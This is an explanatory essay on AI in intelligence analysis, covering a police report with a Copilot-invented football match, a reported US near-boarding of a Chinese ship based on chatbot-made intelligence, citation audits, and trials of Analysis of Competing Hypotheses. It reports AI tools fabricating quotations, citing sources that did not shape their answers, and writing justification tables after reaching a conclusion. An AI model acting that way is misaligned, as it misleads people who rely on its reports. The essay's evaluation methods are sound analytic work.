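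All seven of the Amsterdam errors made the disorder, or the fans' part in it, look worse. If careless mistakes were equally likely to make things look better or worse, all seven would make them look worse about once in 128 times. That figure overstates the evidence of bias, because Cooke chose which errors to list and several may have a common origin. Still, the pattern fits his finding that confirmation bias about the fans influenced both what the police told the group and how strongly they said it. The Home Affairs Committee agreed. Cooke found no evidence that antisemitism played a part.

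### Evidence the police did not seek or did not pass on

The report would have been lopsided even with all eight errors corrected. The force consulted Dutch police but apparently no other force that had policed Maccabi's more recent European matches. It spoke to a national Jewish security charity, whose representative warned that he did not speak for local people. It consulted Birmingham's Jewish community only after recommending the ban.

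The police also gave too little weight to some of the evidence they held. In early September they received intelligence, which they rated as high-confidence, that some people in local communities were calling on others to "arm themselves" before the match. The Home Affairs Committee found that the police still focused on the danger from the visiting fans in what they presented to the advisory group.

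This matters even if a ban was defensible. Both inquiries accept that the match was high-risk. But if much of the danger was *to* the fans, the group might have looked harder at ways to protect them, such as escorting them in a sealed-off "bubble". Auditing the report sentence by sentence would not have raised that question.

West Midlands Police had a dedicated intelligence unit that should have caught some of this, but Cooke found that part of the material in the written report never passed through it, and that the commander responsible for intelligence took no part in preparing the report. So the force didn't properly validate what it relied on. The report still went out, with approval from the most senior level, to a group whose chair had asked for "robust" information. The group did not challenge the account of Amsterdam, although official Dutch reports on what happened there were public.

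The claims then spread. One officer told inspectors that the force had drawn its main messages for the media from the written report. A member of the public who heard the story in a police statement, an interview and a parliamentary hearing could easily have thought it was well corroborated, when it had only been repeated.

It took far too long to trace the source of the West Ham sentence. On 1 December the chief constable, Craig Guildford, told MPs that it came from "social media scraping". On 6 January he said it came from a Google search and that the force did not use AI. He corrected this in a letter dated 12 January, 80 days after the advisory group's meeting. The Home Affairs Committee accepted that he had not intentionally misled it, because an officer had used Copilot without authorisation and senior commanders were not told at first. A judgement log listing the tools and documents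 behind the report would have let the force trace the sentence in minutes, if the officer had filled it in honestly.

Guildford has since retired. The Independent Office for Police Conduct, which investigates complaints against police in England and Wales, announced an investigation on 19 January 2026. It covers the officers who gathered and presented the information, and it was still open when the MPs published their report on 22 February. Cooke inspected how well the force worked, not whether any individual had committed misconduct, so his letter can't replace the investigation's findings.

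### The Chinese ship

The second case is more alarming, and the public evidence for it is much thinner. In *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026), published on 18 September, CNN reported that an intelligence report had circulated across the American military in the spring, during the war with Iran. The intelligence report stated that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme.

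According to other outlets relaying CNN's account, the sequence began when an analyst at a special operations command asked a chatbot about intelligence on the ship's manifest (its cargo list) that had originated with US Special Operations Command Pacific in Hawaii. The chatbot combined public information with secret signals intelligence (intercepted communications and other electronic signals) and misidentified the material on board. The analyst then used AI again to format the findings as a standard intelligence report, and sent it out.

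Commanders began preparing to intercept the ship. Armed personnel were getting ready to board and aircraft were in the air. According to Perfil's *Estados Unidos estuvo a punto de abordar un barco chino* (2026), officials then went back to the original data, found that it did not support the identification of the cargo, and called off the operation. One of CNN's sources called the report "entirely false" and said it "almost started a war".

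Readers can apply the same audit to this story. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026), like the other versions, relies on CNN's report, which relies on four unnamed people. A dozen articles about the ship would therefore count as one source, or at best four. The count would be lower than four if two of those people heard about the incident from the same colleague.

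Outlets also differ on how many sources supported each detail. Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* attributes the account of armed personnel preparing to board to all four sources. Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder* cites all four only for the general move to intercept the ship, and two for the armed personnel. Perfil also cites two for the armed personnel. The more specific versions are probably right, but a reader who saw only the Ynetnews article would think the most dramatic detail had four sources instead of two.

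Three senators have asked for inspectors general, the watchdogs inside government departments, to investigate. Their letter cites public reports of the incident, so it adds no evidence that the incident happened. Gulf News' *3 US Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* notes that the material the senators released does not independently establish that it did. An inspector general with access to the analyst's prompts could establish whether it happened.

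Nobody has yet published the ship's name, the date, or what the ship was really carrying, and CNN could not determine the cargo. The Pentagon and the command in Hawaii did not respond to CNN's questions. We also don't know whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government one, though this may not matter much. Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China with false intel* quotes a former official who described the internal tools as "mostly just copies of the commercial stuff wearing lipstick".

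It is also unclear how the chatbot went wrong. It might have misread a clear entry in the manifest, guessed at a vague one, or taken an intercepted conversation about another ship to be about this one. Each error would need a different fix. We also don't know whether the report gave a probability, or whether the analyst checked the chatbot's answer before sending it. Any claim that boarding the ship would have led to fighting is speculation, including the source's statement that it nearly did.

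My best reading of this evidence would be that something like the incident probably happened, and that the finer details deserve less trust.

### Where the errors entered

| Error | Where it entered | What gave it authority | Check that would have caught it |
|---|---|---|---|
| West Ham match | A Copilot search | A police report with senior approval | Looking up the fixture list |
| 5,000 officers | Between an unrecorded call and the written report | Apparent knowledge of what Dutch police had said | Comparing the report with the force's own record |
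| Fans throwing people into the river | While someone summarised events in Amsterdam | The same | Reading the official Dutch reports for who did what |
| Nuclear components | A chatbot's reading of intelligence on the cargo | The standard format of an intelligence report | Going back to the manifest and the intercepts |

The West Ham error was the easiest of these to catch, because anyone with a phone could have checked it without access to secret material. The claim about the ship was harder to check. Only people with clearance could open the intercepts, and whoever compared them with the report also had to know enough about nuclear equipment to judge whether they matched. A cargo list doesn't normally include what each item is for, so "the ship is carrying this pump" may be a fact from the manifest, while "this pump is for a weapons programme" is an inference.

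In both cases, readers of the finished document could not tell its strong claims from its weak ones. People can recognise a chatbot's answer on a screen, but once the analyst had used AI to put it in the standard format, it looked like the work of an organisation with sources, editors and a review process. Ynetnews makes this point about the ship and notes that military decision-makers are used to treating such documents as reliable. In Birmingham, the silver commander's report gave the claim about the West Ham match the same appearance of reliability.

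An agency could require drafters to label each AI-generated claim and keep the label when someone copies the claim into another document. The label would have warned the ship's pursuers earlier, but it would not have helped with the canal story if a person had garbled it. Readers who see the label on every paragraph will also soon stop noticing it.

In the ship case, someone did stop the operation, but only when aircraft were already flying, and one late success is little evidence of how often such human checks work. People might never have rechecked a report that led to a less dramatic mistake, such as adding a name to a watch list.

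### Measuring whether AI output is properly sourced

American analysts already follow sourcing rules that an evaluator can apply to software. ODNI's analytic standards require them to describe the quality and credibility of their sources and to distinguish information from their assumptions and judgements. A separate directive, number 206, requires them to cite the information that a report's judgements depend on.

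An evaluator can test an AI summary by calculating the share of claims that have a supporting citation and the share of citations that support the claim they are attached to. Suppose a summary makes 40 claims, 30 of them have one citation each, and 24 of those citations support their claims. Then 80% of the citations are good, but only 60% of the claims have support. A vendor who advertises "80% citation accuracy" has left out the ten claims with no citation.

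In *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023) checked the citations given by four AI search tools. Human judges found that citations fully supported 51.5% of the sentences, and that 74.5% of the citations supported the sentence they accompanied. Answers that seemed more fluent and useful tended to have worse citations. This may be because tools that copy closely from their sources are easy to verify but dull to read, while tools that write more freely add material their sources don't contain.

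Those tools are now old. In a larger and more recent test, the European Broadcasting Union and BBC's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), journalists from 22 public broadcasters assessed about 3,000 answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity to questions about the news. They found serious sourcing problems, such as missing or misleading attributions, in 31% of the answers and major inaccuracies in 20%. Developers have replaced many of the models since then, so the rates may have fallen.

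Both tests used public material, much of it written clearly by professionals for a general reader, so they don't show how a system would do on intelligence files. An agency's assistant might do better because it searches a closed set of documents rather than the whole web, or worse because intercepts and field reports are fragmentary and full of codenames. Neither test measured whether an answer described how reliable its sources were, which the American standards require and which matters a great deal when the source is a paid informant.

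An average can hide the few mistakes that matter most, as it can with calibration error, so an evaluator should separately score the claims that the conclusion depends on.

### What a citation cannot prove

A citation is evidence for a claim only if the source contains what the report attributes to it. OSNews describes how the technology site Ars Technica published direct quotations attributed to the blog of Scott Shambaugh, a programmer, who had never written them. Ars Technica's editor confirmed that an AI tool had fabricated the quotations. Shambaugh guesses that the tool could not open his blog, which blocks AI programs, and produced plausible quotations instead. The article named a real person and a real website, so checking only that the source existed would not have exposed the fabrication.

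A more common fault is citing a real document that doesn't support the claim, as with the canal. A document can also support the claim but be wrong. If an informant lied in his first report, every later summary could cite that report accurately and still be wrong. The audit ends at the original source, and someone then has to judge whether that source was reliable.

An AI model may also cite a document that didn't shape its answer. It might reach a conclusion from a rumour in the file, then cite a respectable report that happens to agree. An auditor who opens the report will find the claim there and won't know that the conclusion came from the rumour. The auditor can check for this by running the system again without the cited report, as Sarfati and colleagues did with news articles. If the answer doesn't change, it probably didn't depend on that report.

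Some agencies may want to use a second language model to check the citations, so that every claim gets checked. This is probably a reasonable way to find obvious mismatches. But the second model may miss the same errors as the first, and it can only compare the text with the documents it has been given. People should still check the claims that could lead to an arrest or a boarding.

Omission is the hardest fault to find by tracing a report back to its sources. The West Midlands report could have cited a genuine Dutch document for every sentence, described one torn flag and one assaulted taxi driver, and passed every citation check, yet still included too little about the threat from people in Birmingham who were talking about arming themselves. To notice the gap, a reviewer needs the whole intelligence file, including what the author left out, and enough time to read it with a different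 explanation in mind.

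## Structured analytic techniques and whether they work

Intelligence agencies use structured analytic techniques, which are written, step-by-step procedures meant to expose the assumptions, alternatives and gaps in an analysis. In *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy*, Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018) recount that these techniques were once optional for American analysts. A 2004 law made them compulsory after the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the invasion of Iraq, which reviewers blamed partly on intelligence failures. The paper adds that agencies adopted most of the techniques because they looked sensible, and did little to test them.

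A language model can run any of these techniques in minutes, so an evaluator may receive an AI-written assessment with a tidy table of hypotheses and have to decide how much the table adds.

### Four shorter techniques

Suppose a warehouse full of spare parts for the air force burns down, and the investigators lean towards sabotage by a foreign state.

In a key assumptions check, they write down that conclusion and list everything that must be true for it to hold, including unstated assumptions. For each item, they ask why they believe it and what could make it false. Then they work out what would follow if the weaker assumptions were false. They might discover that they had assumed only the owner knew the alarm code. RAND quotes the official commission on Iraq's supposed weapons, which found American analysts "too wedded to their assumptions about Saddam's intentions".

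In devil's advocacy, one person builds the strongest case she can against the team's conclusion. She challenges the reliability of the evidence, looks for what is missing, and tests the reasoning. Her colleagues know she would have objected to any conclusion, so they learn nothing from her objecting and have to judge her arguments on their merits.

In a premortem, the team imagines that a year has passed and their conclusion has turned out to be wrong. Working alone, each person writes down how that happened, and the team then checks the most plausible explanations against the file. People who hesitate to criticise a colleague's theory may find it easier to explain an imaginary failure.

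An indicator list sets out in advance what the investigators would expect to see if each explanation were true, who will look for it, and by when. If a foreign state is running a campaign against the air force's suppliers, there might be a 30% chance of a fire at another supplier within six months, compared with 1% if it isn't. A second fire would then multiply the odds of a campaign by 30. Six months without one would multiply them by 0.70/0.99, or about 0.7, which is only weak evidence against a campaign.

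### Analysis of Competing Hypotheses

The best-known technique is Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH), which Richards Heuer developed at the CIA and described in a chapter of the same name in his book *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999). Niemoczynski (2025) writes in *Applying Epistemology to Analysis* that Heuer's work is still widely influential.

Heuer thought that most analysts pick the answer that feels right, look for evidence that supports it, and stop when they find some. They don't notice that most of the same evidence would also support a rival answer. ACH makes them consider all the answers together and try to knock each one down. It has eight steps:

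1. List the possible hypotheses, preferably with a group of people who see the problem differently.
2. List the evidence and arguments, including assumptions and anything that ought to be there but isn't.
3. Draw a table with the hypotheses across the top and the evidence down the side. Take one item of evidence at a time and mark whether it is consistent with each hypothesis.
4. Reword the hypotheses if necessary. Remove evidence that does not help to tell them apart, but keep a record of it.
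5. Work down each column, trying to disprove that hypothesis. The one with the fewest marks against it is probably the most likely.
6. Ask how the conclusion would change if the few items that matter most were wrong, misleading or open to another reading.
7. Report how likely all the hypotheses are, not just the leading one.
8. List future events that would suggest the conclusion is wrong.

The investigators' table for the warehouse fire might look like this, with a double minus for evidence that counts strongly against a hypothesis:

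| Evidence | Accident | Fraud by the owner | Foreign sabotage |
|---|---|---|---|
| The fire began at 2 a.m. | + | + | + |
| The owner denies any part in it | + | + | + |
| There was petrol on the floor, though the warehouse stored none | −− | + | + |
| An electrician had passed the wiring a week earlier | − | + | + |
| Someone had switched off the alarm with the owner's code | − | + | − |
| The insurance had lapsed a month earlier | + | −− | + |
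| Minuses | 4 | 2 | 1 |

The top two rows fit every hypothesis, so the investigators remove them in step 4. Heuer treated Saddam Hussein's public statements in much the same way in his own example, about whether Iraq would retaliate after the United States bombed its intelligence headquarters in 1993. Saddam might do the opposite of what he promised or threatened.

Sabotage has the fewest minuses, so the investigators tentatively favour it. In step 6 they see how much this conclusion depends on the insurance. If the owner had a second policy with another company, fraud would have no minuses and would lead. They should therefore call other insurers before they accuse a foreign government. For step 8 they might list a late insurance claim or a similar fire at another supplier.

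The table includes only hypotheses that someone has thought of. Suppose the owner had sacked a night watchman in the spring, and the watchman knew the code. The table has no column for him, even though he would have no minuses. Heuer stresses this danger and warns against dropping a hypothesis merely because there is no evidence for it, since a competent adversary who is deceiving the analysts will leave little evidence of the deception.

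His example is India's nuclear tests of 1998. American intelligence had reported no sign that India would test soon. He argues that analysts using ACH would have considered whether India was hiding its preparations. That seems likely, but he wrote it after the tests, so it is weak evidence that the technique would have helped at the time.

### Where counting minuses goes wrong

Suppose a second warehouse burns down, and the only possible explanations are sabotage and fraud. The investigators have five items of evidence. The last column gives each item's likelihood ratio in favour of sabotage.

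| Evidence | Sabotage | Fraud | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| The owner was away that night | − | + | 0.8 |
| The business lost money last year | − | + | 0.8 |
| The warehouse was half empty | − | + | 0.8 |
| Nobody has claimed responsibility | − | + | 0.8 |
| The insurance had lapsed | + | − | 10 |
| Minuses | 4 | 1 | |

By the count, fraud wins easily. But if sabotage and fraud were equally likely to begin with, and the five items are independent, the odds of sabotage are

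0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 10 = 4.1 to 1, or about 80%.

Giving the lapsed policy a double minus doesn't change the result, because fraud still wins four to two. It would take eleven items as weak as the owner's absence to outweigh the lapsed policy.

The table also has no place for the base rate. If foreign states start only one in 50 of the fires that are either sabotage or fraud, the odds of sabotage begin at 1 to 49. The evidence raises them to 4.1 to 49, a probability of about 8%. The eight steps don't require the investigators to look up the base rate, though Heuer's wide definition of evidence would let them include it.

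Mandel and colleagues criticise ACH for ignoring evidence in favour of a hypothesis. Suppose the investigators learn that a foreign intelligence officer had rented a flat opposite the warehouse. This is possible under either explanation, so a hurried analyst might put a plus in both columns and delete the row, even though the rental is far more probable if the fire was sabotage.

Heuer gave more weight to evidence against a hypothesis than to evidence for it, because one piece of evidence can be enough to reject a hypothesis but no amount can prove one. Mandel and colleagues reply that this reasoning suits universal claims such as "all swans are white", which one black swan disproves. Intelligence questions are usually about particular events, and a single piece of evidence rarely rules out an explanation for such an event.

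Their other complaint is that the marks are too coarse. Suppose three analysts agree that five items count weakly against sabotage and that three items count more strongly against fraud. Each gives sabotage five single minuses. For fraud, the first analyst gives three double minuses, making six. The second gives two doubles and a single, making five. The third saves double minuses for overwhelming evidence and gives three singles. One analyst now favours sabotage, one has a tie and one favours fraud, although they agree about the evidence. (The paper gives the first and third results the wrong way round, but the point stands.)

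### What Heuer would say

Heuer anticipated part of this. He calls the count "only a rough ranking", because some evidence matters more than the rest, and insists that the analyst, not the table, must make the decision. On this view, the table is meant to make people consider each item of evidence and each rival hypothesis in turn.

He also suggests a weighted version, in which the analyst can replace the plus or minus in each cell with the probability of seeing the evidence if that hypothesis were true. Dividing one column's figure by another's in the same row gives the likelihood ratio for those two hypotheses, so the analyst can use the table for ordinary probability calculations. Others have built versions of ACH on this principle.

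The reply is a fair reading of Heuer, but if the analyst may overrule the count, the count contributes little to the conclusion. Agencies that train people to add up minuses are then teaching them something Heuer thought unreliable. The weighted version is sounder, but analysts may have to guess the figures it needs, and they still have to avoid counting one informant's reports several times.

### Fifty analysts and four tribes

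Mandel and colleagues ran an experiment to test whether ACH makes people think better. They recruited 50 British intelligence analysts, most of them fairly new, with an average of 14 months in the job. They randomly assigned half to learn ACH and use it on a problem. The other half worked on the problem however they liked and learned ACH afterwards.

The problem concerned a detained man from an invented region with four tribes, two friendly and two hostile. The tribes made up 5%, 20%, 30% and 45% of the population. The analysts were told what share of each tribe had each of 12 characteristics, such as speaking a certain language or being under 40, and which of these the man had. They then gave the probability that he belonged to each tribe. If the characteristics are independent, the correct answers are 8%, 15%, 46% and 31%.

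| Method | Average error, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Random numbers | 33 |
| Analysts using ACH | 26 |
| Analysts using any method they liked | 21 |
| All analysts, after adjusting each one's answers to add up to 100% | 15 |
| Answering 25% for every tribe | 13 |
| Repeating the tribes' shares of the population | 10 |
| Average of all 50 analysts' adjusted answers | 9 |

The rows for 25% and for population shares come from simple arithmetic on the correct answers. An analyst who ignored all 12 characteristics and answered with the base rates would have done far better than the typical analyst in either group.

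The ACH group did slightly worse than the others, but the difference could easily be due to chance. The 95% interval runs from ACH being about 2 points better to 11 points worse. Mandel and colleagues overstate this result when they write that the analysts left to their own devices performed better. The trial does show that ACH is unlikely to have helped much on this problem. It also didn't help analysts put the tribes in the right order, which is what its defenders usually say it is for.

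ACH did make analysts much better at recognising which characteristics were useful. Their ratings had a correlation of 0.68 with true usefulness, compared with 0.17 for analysts who didn't use it. But recognising the useful evidence hardly improved the accuracy of answers in the ACH group, while in the other group it went with noticeably better accuracy. The researchers suspect that working across the rows helps people see what matters, but that adding up the minuses then loses the benefit. They had not predicted this result, so someone should repeat the experiment before relying on it.

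Defenders of ACH can object that real intelligence doesn't come with exact percentages. Mandel and colleagues reply that they see no reason why ACH should do better on harder problems than on an easy one. Their reply overlooks a limit of the experiment. It gave everyone the four hypotheses and all the evidence, so it could not test whether ACH helps analysts think of a missing hypothesis, such as the sacked watchman, or notice a missing report. ACH might be most useful for those tasks. The experiment also used only one problem with one right answer, and a different set of tribes might have produced a different result.

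### Making probabilities add up to 100%

The man belonged to exactly one of the four tribes, so each analyst's four probabilities should have totalled 100%. On average they totalled 177% in the ACH group and 154% in the other group. When the same analysts gave probabilities for "friendly" and "hostile", the totals were close to 100%. People seem to judge each of several hypotheses separately, without keeping track of the total.

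Probabilities that don't add up to 100% are easy to correct afterwards. Suppose an analyst gives 20%, 30%, 40% and 30%, which add up to 120%. Mandel and colleagues replaced such answers with the nearest set that adds up to 100%, which here means taking 5 points off each to give 15%, 25%, 35% and 25%. Dividing every figure by 1.2 is simpler and gives 17%, 25%, 33% and 25%. In the experiment, the nearest-set method cut the average error from 23 points to 15, and simple division cut it to 13.

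Averaging the adjusted answers of all 50 analysts reduced the error to 9 points, 61% below its original level. Most of the gain from averaging came with the first three analysts. Giving more weight to analysts whose original totals were closer to 100% did no better than a plain average.

The same treatment improved random numbers by about as much, so the 61% is less impressive than it sounds. Random answers that must add up to 100% average about 25% per tribe, which happened to be a decent answer to this problem. But the analysts' answers did contain some knowledge, since averaging more of them steadily improved their ranking of the tribes, while averaging more random numbers did not.

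An agency can apply the same check to software at no cost. If a system is asked about three rival suspects in separate sessions and gives them 80%, 60% and 40%, the figures total 180%, so at least one must be too high, whatever the evidence shows. Rescaling them to total 100% is safe only if exactly one of the hypotheses must be true. If the culprit isn't on the list, rescaling assigns his share of the probability to innocent people.

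### Other trials of ACH

Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019) looked at what 50 analysts, apparently the same ones, wrote down as they worked. The analysts trained in ACH did not follow all its steps. The evidence that it reduced confirmation bias was mixed, and there were signs that it made judgements less consistent. If they skipped steps straight after their training, analysts will probably skip more under a deadline.

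Whitesmith (2020) found no sign that ACH protects analysts against confirmation bias or against giving too much weight to evidence because of when they saw it. Karvetski, Mandel and Irwin (2020) compared ACH with a method that leads people through the probability calculation step by step. Neither method improved accuracy or helped people deal with overlapping evidence, and ACH made their probabilities less coherent. Adjusting and averaging the answers afterwards again produced large gains.

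The older evidence is thin. According to Mandel and colleagues, a small 2008 study found that ACH reduced confirmation bias in people who were not analysts but had no effect on analysts. A 2014 study found that people who did not use ACH were the most accurate, but it was never peer-reviewed and gave too few details to interpret. A 2017 review nonetheless concluded that ACH was effective and had a "highly credible evidence base". That conclusion is hard to reconcile with the experiments, which have found either no benefit or a small one in people who were not analysts.

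Mandel, a critic of ACH, worked on several of these studies. Whitesmith's work is more independent and has similar findings. Together, the studies give agencies little reason to expect better probabilities from ACH, though they don't show that it does serious harm.

### Can a technique correct too much?

Chang and colleagues (2018), who again include Mandel, argue that the problem isn't limited to ACH. They say biases come in opposite pairs, and a technique designed to reduce one can produce the other. Heuer reports that people who use ACH commonly become less sure of what they thought they knew. That would have helped the NATO officials whose 90% claims were true 57% of the time, but the Canadian analysts were already too cautious. Suppose the claims an analyst puts at 75% come true 92% of the time. If ACH persuades her to write 65% instead, the calibration part of her Brier score worsens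 from 0.029 to 0.073. An agency can't know whether its analysts should be more or less confident until it has scored their past judgments.

Their other argument is that splitting a judgement into small pieces can add noise, the random differences between people judging the same thing, although agencies assume it makes the judgement more reliable. The warehouse table contains 18 separate marks, and two analysts could differ on each one. The three analysts who agreed about the evidence but reached three different conclusions are an example of noise.

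Supporters reasonably reply that accuracy is not the only aim. A table also leaves a record. If two analysts disagree about the fire, they can find the row where their judgements differ and argue about that, and a newcomer can see which explanations the team considered. A test that scores only the final probabilities would not measure these benefits. A table with a column for "the main danger is to the visiting fans" might have helped West Midlands Police, because they would have had to fill in that column for the intelligence about local people arming themselves.

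This benefit is plausible and should be tested separately. An evaluator could plant a serious mistake in an assessment, give some reviewers the assessment alone and others the assessment with its ACH table, and compare how often each group finds the mistake. If the table helps, an agency could keep it for review and use another method to produce probabilities. The time needed to fill in the table also matters, because analysts could spend it checking sources.

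### What did work in a forecasting tournament

The Good Judgment Project, which Tetlock helped to lead, entered a forecasting tournament that American intelligence sponsored from 2011 to 2015, and randomly assigned volunteers to different conditions. Some took a probability course that lasted less than an hour and taught them to begin with base rates, average several estimates, and watch for common biases. In each of four years, their Brier scores were 6–11% better than those of people who hadn't taken the course. A 6% improvement would lower a score from 0.200 to 0.188.

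Working in a team also improved accuracy, because members shared information and questioned one another's reasons. Putting the best forecasters in their own teams improved it further. Except for those of the elite teams, these gains are modest, but they come from real questions with known outcomes and much larger samples than any trial of ACH.

The comparison is imperfect because the volunteers answered public questions and could revise their forecasts, whereas most analysts write an assessment of secret evidence and move on. Nobody in the tournament tested ACH against the course on the same questions. Still, the tribe experiment suggests why the course might work better. Starting from the base rate, the course's simplest lesson, would have cut those analysts' error by more than half. Mandel also found in 2015 that analysts made more coherent judgements after learning to draw probabilities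 as trees of counts, much like counting the containers that set off a scanner.

### When an AI system runs the techniques

Software could remove some of the practical objections. It doesn't skip steps out of tiredness, and it can fill in a table of 100 rows as easily as one of six. But the first results with language models were poor. Yousuf, Defelice and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Augmentations to support Analytical Reasoning over Multiple Documents*, gave models three analyst training exercises, each of which involved uncovering a plot from dozens of reports, some of them irrelevant. The models mostly summarised the reports and missed the connections between them. Extra software that tracked the evidence helped them sort relevant reports from irrelevant ones, but their reasoning stayed superficial. The best model tested was GPT-4, so these results are now out of date.

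*Before the Action* (Zhong, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a much larger test, HypoArena, with 988 cases drawn from scientific papers, company accounts, reports on computer failures and official accident investigations. AI agents rewrote each original document to leave out its conclusions. Experts checked 60 of the rewritten cases and passed 92%. The task was to propose hypotheses worth investigating and give the evidence for each.

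Fifteen language models did this twice. They first answered directly, and the second time they could choose from a library of 12 structured techniques, including ACH, the key assumptions check, devil's advocacy and the premortem, and apply several in sequence before answering. Another AI model compared the answers in pairs and picked the better one, based on how well the hypotheses fitted the facts, how insightful and well supported they were, and, where a model could offer several, how varied and useful they were. It judged each pair in both orders because AI judges can favour whichever answer comes first. The results were converted into ratings like those used in chess.

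The techniques raised the ratings of nine models and lowered those of six, but eight of the 15 ratings changed by less than ten points. Kimi K2.5, the weakest model, gained 88 points. In chess, a player with an 88-point advantage would be expected to beat their opponent about 62% of the time. Claude Opus 4.6, one of the strongest models, lost nearly 60 points. Across all the models, how much the techniques helped was not clearly related to how strong the model was.

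The kind of case made more difference:

| Field | Cases | Hypotheses wanted | Models that did better with the techniques |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accident investigation | 103 | Several | 12 of 15 |
| Finance | 114 | Several | 11 of 15 |
| Computer failures | 146 | Several | 10 of 15 |
| Machine learning | 218 | One | 5 of 15 |
| Social science | 163 | One | 4 of 15 |
| Biomedicine | 244 | One | 2 of 15 |

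Perhaps the techniques help a model think of more explanations, which is an advantage only when it may submit more than one. Zhong and colleagues noticed a related fault they call candidate compression, in which some models worked out several good explanations but left most of them out of the final answer. An agency that uses such a system should keep and read the intermediate working, since a discarded explanation may be the right one.

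The result for accident investigation is encouraging because that field is the closest of these to detective work, but the evidence that the techniques help there comes from a single AI judge. Experts compared 1,500 pairs of answers and ranked the models much as the AI judge did, but they covered only finance, social science and biomedicine, and in biomedicine the agreement was weak. A second AI judge gave similar rankings overall, but it agreed with the first on only about two-thirds of individual pairs, and it compared only answers written without the techniques.

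More importantly, nobody checked whether the hypotheses were true. The judge assessed how good the proposals were, and a well-argued proposal can be wrong. The study also can't show whether the techniques improve calibration, because the models gave no probabilities, or which technique helped, because each model chose its own. And a model that runs several techniques does more work before it answers, so it might have gained as much from being told to think for longer.

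### A table written after the answer

Suppose a detective asks a system to assess the warehouse fire using ACH, and it returns a table in which fraud has the fewest minuses. The table doesn't prove that the system weighed the alternatives, though the detective may think it does. It would look the same if the system had picked fraud based on the first page of the file, or on his remark that the owner looked shifty, and then chosen marks to match.

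People do this too, and Heuer's instructions allow it. If the table points to a different conclusion from the analyst's, he tells her to add whatever she left out until it reflects her best judgement. That is reasonable for a thinking aid, but it means that a table that matches its author's conclusion is almost no evidence for it, because she would have revised the table to match whatever she believed.

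An evaluator can test whether a model's written reasons include the evidence that influenced its forecast by changing the evidence and running the whole analysis again. Removing news articles showed that these reasons could leave out what had influenced the forecast. A table gives the evaluator more entries to check.

| Change to the file | What should happen | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| The owner doubled his insurance instead of letting it lapse | The marks in that row change, and fraud becomes more likely | Fraud's position doesn't move, or unrelated rows change to keep it where it was |
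| The fire began at 3 a.m. instead of 2 a.m. | Nothing | The ranking changes |
| The detective adds that he suspects the owner | Nothing | Minuses against fraud disappear |
| The columns appear in a different order | Nothing | Whichever hypothesis comes first does better |

A language model's answers vary from run to run, so one comparison proves little. The evaluator might run each version of the file 20 times. If fraud ranks first in 4 runs with the lapsed policy and in 17 with the doubled one, the insurance is clearly affecting the result. If the figures are 16 and 17, something else is producing the conclusion, and she should look for it in the rest of the file or in the instructions.

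The evaluator can make this kind of rationalisation harder by having the system mark each row in a separate session, without seeing the other rows or anyone's theory, and letting an ordinary program combine the marks. The system then can't adjust its marks to fit a running total. It may still favour one hypothesis, because it can guess from a single row who the suspect is, and it will miss any connection between rows. Asking the system for the probability of each piece of evidence, as Heuer suggested, gives the program better inputs than minuses, provided that someone has grouped the reports that share a source.

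Passing these tests would show that the table affects the conclusion, but not that the table improves it. To test for improvement, the agency needs closed cases with reliable answers. It can run the system on each case with and without the technique, record the probabilities, and compare the Brier scores. Both versions should have the same computing time, or the agency might credit ACH with gains that came from extra computing time.

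## Deciding when to rely on the system

A navy commander is watching a freighter that will leave his patrol area tonight. His analysts' system gives a 90% probability that the ship is carrying smuggled missile parts. Whether he should send a boarding party depends on how much harm he would do by boarding an innocent ship and how much by letting the parts through.

### The probability an action needs

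Suppose boarding an innocent ship would cost 20, on whatever scale his government uses to compare harms, and letting a guilty one go would cost 5. If p is the probability that the parts are on board, the expected losses are:

- Boarding: (1 − p) × 20
- Letting it go: p × 5

The two are equal when p is 80%, so he should board only above that. The general rule is

threshold = cost of acting wrongly / (cost of acting wrongly + cost of wrongly holding back)

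At 90%, the expected loss is 2 for boarding and 4.5 for letting the ship go, so he should board. But if the system is overconfident and only 70% of its 90% claims come true, the expected loss is 6 for boarding and 3.5 for letting the ship go, so he would make the wrong choice by relying on the stated figure. If the system had said 99% when the true probability was 90%, its overconfidence would have done no harm here, because he should board either way.

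A report that does not justify boarding a ship may still justify a milder response, such as following it with a drone. If following the ship would do only 0.5 units of harm when it is innocent, and would prevent the same loss of 5 when it is guilty, then following is justified once the probability of guilt exceeds 9%.

Sometimes the commander can also wait for more evidence. Friedman and Zeckhauser (2014) argue in *Handling and Mishandling Estimative Probability* that a statement of confidence is most useful when it tells the decision-maker how far new information might move the estimate. Suppose his corrected figure is 70%, and a photograph due in an hour is equally likely to raise it to 95% or lower it to 45%. If he decides now, his best choice is to let the ship go, with an expected loss of 3.5. If he waits, he will either board at 95% (an expected loss of 1) or let it go at 45% (an expected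 loss of 2.25), which averages about 1.6. The photograph reduces his expected loss by about 1.9, so he should wait unless the delay would add more than that. A photograph that could move the estimate only to 65% or 75% would not reduce his expected loss, since he would let the ship go in both cases.

### Who sets the costs, and what the law adds

The 20 and the 5 are political judgements for the commander's government to make. Vendors often make such judgements without meaning to. For example, software that raises an alert when the probability reaches 50% treats a false alarm and a miss as equally bad.

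Analysts should not adjust their probabilities to allow for the consequences of a mistake. An analyst who believes 85% might write 75% because boarding an innocent ship would be a disaster. The commander's 80% threshold already allows for that disaster, so her caution counts it twice and stops a boarding he should have ordered. Friedman and Zeckhauser also point out that caution can push a probability up or down. It lowers the probability when the question is whether a raid has found its target, and raises it when the question is whether terrorists are about to attack.

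The law may forbid an action however high the probability. In peacetime, the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea lets a warship board a foreign merchant ship on the high seas only on a few grounds, such as suspected piracy or slave trading. Smuggling missile parts is not one of them, so even at a probability of 99% the commander would normally need the consent of the country whose flag the ship flies, or some other legal authority.

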